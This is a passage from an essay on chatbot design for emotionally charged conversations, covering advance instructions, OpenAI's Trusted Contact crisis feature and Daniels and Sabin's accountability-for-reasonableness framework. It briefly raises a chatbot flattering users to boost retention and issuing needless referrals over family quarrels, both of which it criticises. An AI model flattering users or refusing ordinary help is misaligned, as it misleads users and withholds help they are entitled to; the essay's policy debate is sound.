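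Few people write advance instructions without help. In a 2006 trial by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues with 469 people who had severe mental illness, 61% of those offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive or appointed someone to make decisions for them, compared with 3% of those given written information and a list of places to get help. A settings page is much closer to the written information, so a company that wants people to use advance instructions should have the chatbot offer to help write them, ideally when the user is calm.

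Mara's instruction on Sunday was to ask what else might explain her sister's behaviour before taking Mara's side. This has less authority than a directive, which usually takes effect when a professional finds that the patient can't currently make decisions. Nobody will examine Mara, and being angry at one in the morning doesn't make an adult incapable of making decisions, so she can still change her mind.

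People in one emotional state are bad at predicting what they will want in another, even when they are calm. This weakens the usual argument for holding Mara to what she wanted on Sunday, which is that she was calmer then. She may have forgotten how lonely these nights are. A calm person can also judge her situation less accurately than an upset one. Suppose a woman tells her chatbot on Sunday, "When I'm upset with my husband, remind me that he means well," and on Tuesday he hits her. Her anger is a response to something her Sunday instruction didn't account for, and a chatbot that held her to that instruction would be helping her husband.

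So the test for giving weight to an earlier instruction should be whether the person foresaw this kind of situation and has learned nothing important since, not whether they were calm. Mara's instruction passes on an ordinary bad night, when the chatbot could say, "You asked me to check this with you first. Do you still want me to?" It would fail if her sister had just admitted cancelling out of spite. How strictly the chatbot follows an instruction should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A reminder takes a few seconds of Mara's time, so the chatbot needs little certainty before giving it, but it would need much more before refusing all night to take her side.

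People could choose for themselves how hard their instructions are to undo. Washington State lets people writing a psychiatric directive say whether they will be able to revoke it while they lack capacity. Gambling firms in Britain let customers lower their deposit limits at once but make them wait a day before a higher limit takes effect. Mara might similarly choose to have any deletion of her Sunday instruction take effect the next morning.

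OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a way for adult users to choose in advance another adult who may be contacted in a crisis. The person they name has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring suggests a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

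Letting users choose in advance who will be alerted is better than notifying someone they never chose. A suicidal man who doesn't want a hotline can have his brother alerted if he picked him months earlier, and human review should catch many false alarms. But NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up. Because the contact must accept first, it also may not help on the night it is set up. NDTV adds that some users may see an alert as a breach of privacy. A person who fears an alert may stop telling the chatbot the truth.

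Users can remove their contact at any time, so the man could remove his brother on the very night he had named him for, perhaps just after ChatGPT warned him about the notification. A 24-hour delay would prevent that, and might be the right design for him. But if a woman had named her husband and has since become afraid of him, a delay could let him get a message about her state of mind on the day she tried to remove him. OpenAI's rule protects her but not the man. A company could make the delay optional, or let people name a second contact who is told if they remove the first, but neither would help someone whose partner stood over her while she filled in the form.

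### Reasons, appeal and revision

Every method so far leaves somebody with a reply or a rule they disagree with. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to cover. People couldn't agree on principles for rationing care, but insurers had to decide anyway. Daniels and Sabin proposed "accountability for reasonableness", which sets four conditions for a legitimate decision:

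- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the problem.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

Publishing a rulebook only partly achieves publicity. If a company's default is to question Mara, she should be able to find out why, which groups' judgements the company relied on, and how they divided. A jury's record would let the company tell her that eight of twelve jurors preferred this default and that most people in her position didn't, which is more honest than saying that experts helped design it.

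Relevance rules out some reasons that companies act on. Mara could accept "the chatbot can't know why your sister cancelled" as relevant, even if it annoyed her. She has no reason to accept "agreeing with you improves our retention figures". Legal risk is less clear-cut. Daniels and Sabin allowed insurers to consider cost, because money spent on one patient isn't available for another. A company could similarly argue that a ruinous lawsuit would take the chatbot away from everyone. That would justify some caution about suicide, but it would hardly justify a referral every time a user describes a family quarrel.

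An appeal can change next month's rule or correct a mistake about Mara's account, such as wrongly treating her as a teenager, but it can't change the reply she gets tonight. Tonight, the chatbot can say what it is declining to do and let her argue. It might say, "I can be on your side without guessing why your sister did it. If that's not what you need, tell me what I'm missing." If Mara then mentions a text in which her sister admits the reason, the chatbot has better evidence and should change its answer.

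The main objection to Daniels and Sabin's approach is that an organisation can meet the first two conditions and still choose badly, because many conflicting rules have relevant reasons behind them. Psychiatrists A and C both had relevant reasons for their views on disclaimers, and the four conditions don't determine which view to adopt. The conditions do make the choice provisional. A company that adopted C's disclaimers would have to say so, watch whether people broke off conversations, and reconsider if many did. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement among experts as a sign that a case needs more caution or human review, and a company could also use such disagreement to decide which rules to revisit first.

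Enforcement is the hardest condition for companies to meet alone. As with public consultations, an outside body would have to check that companies answer appeals and that the answers affect later models.

Relying on appeals would also favour people with the energy to make them. Someone who felt dismissed at one in the morning is more likely to close the app than to write a complaint, so the reviewing body would have to look for problems itself. With users' permission, it could sample conversations in which the chatbot declined a request and ask those users a week later which reply they would have wanted. It would still not hear from Mara's sister, so one member should be assigned to argue for the people users talk about.
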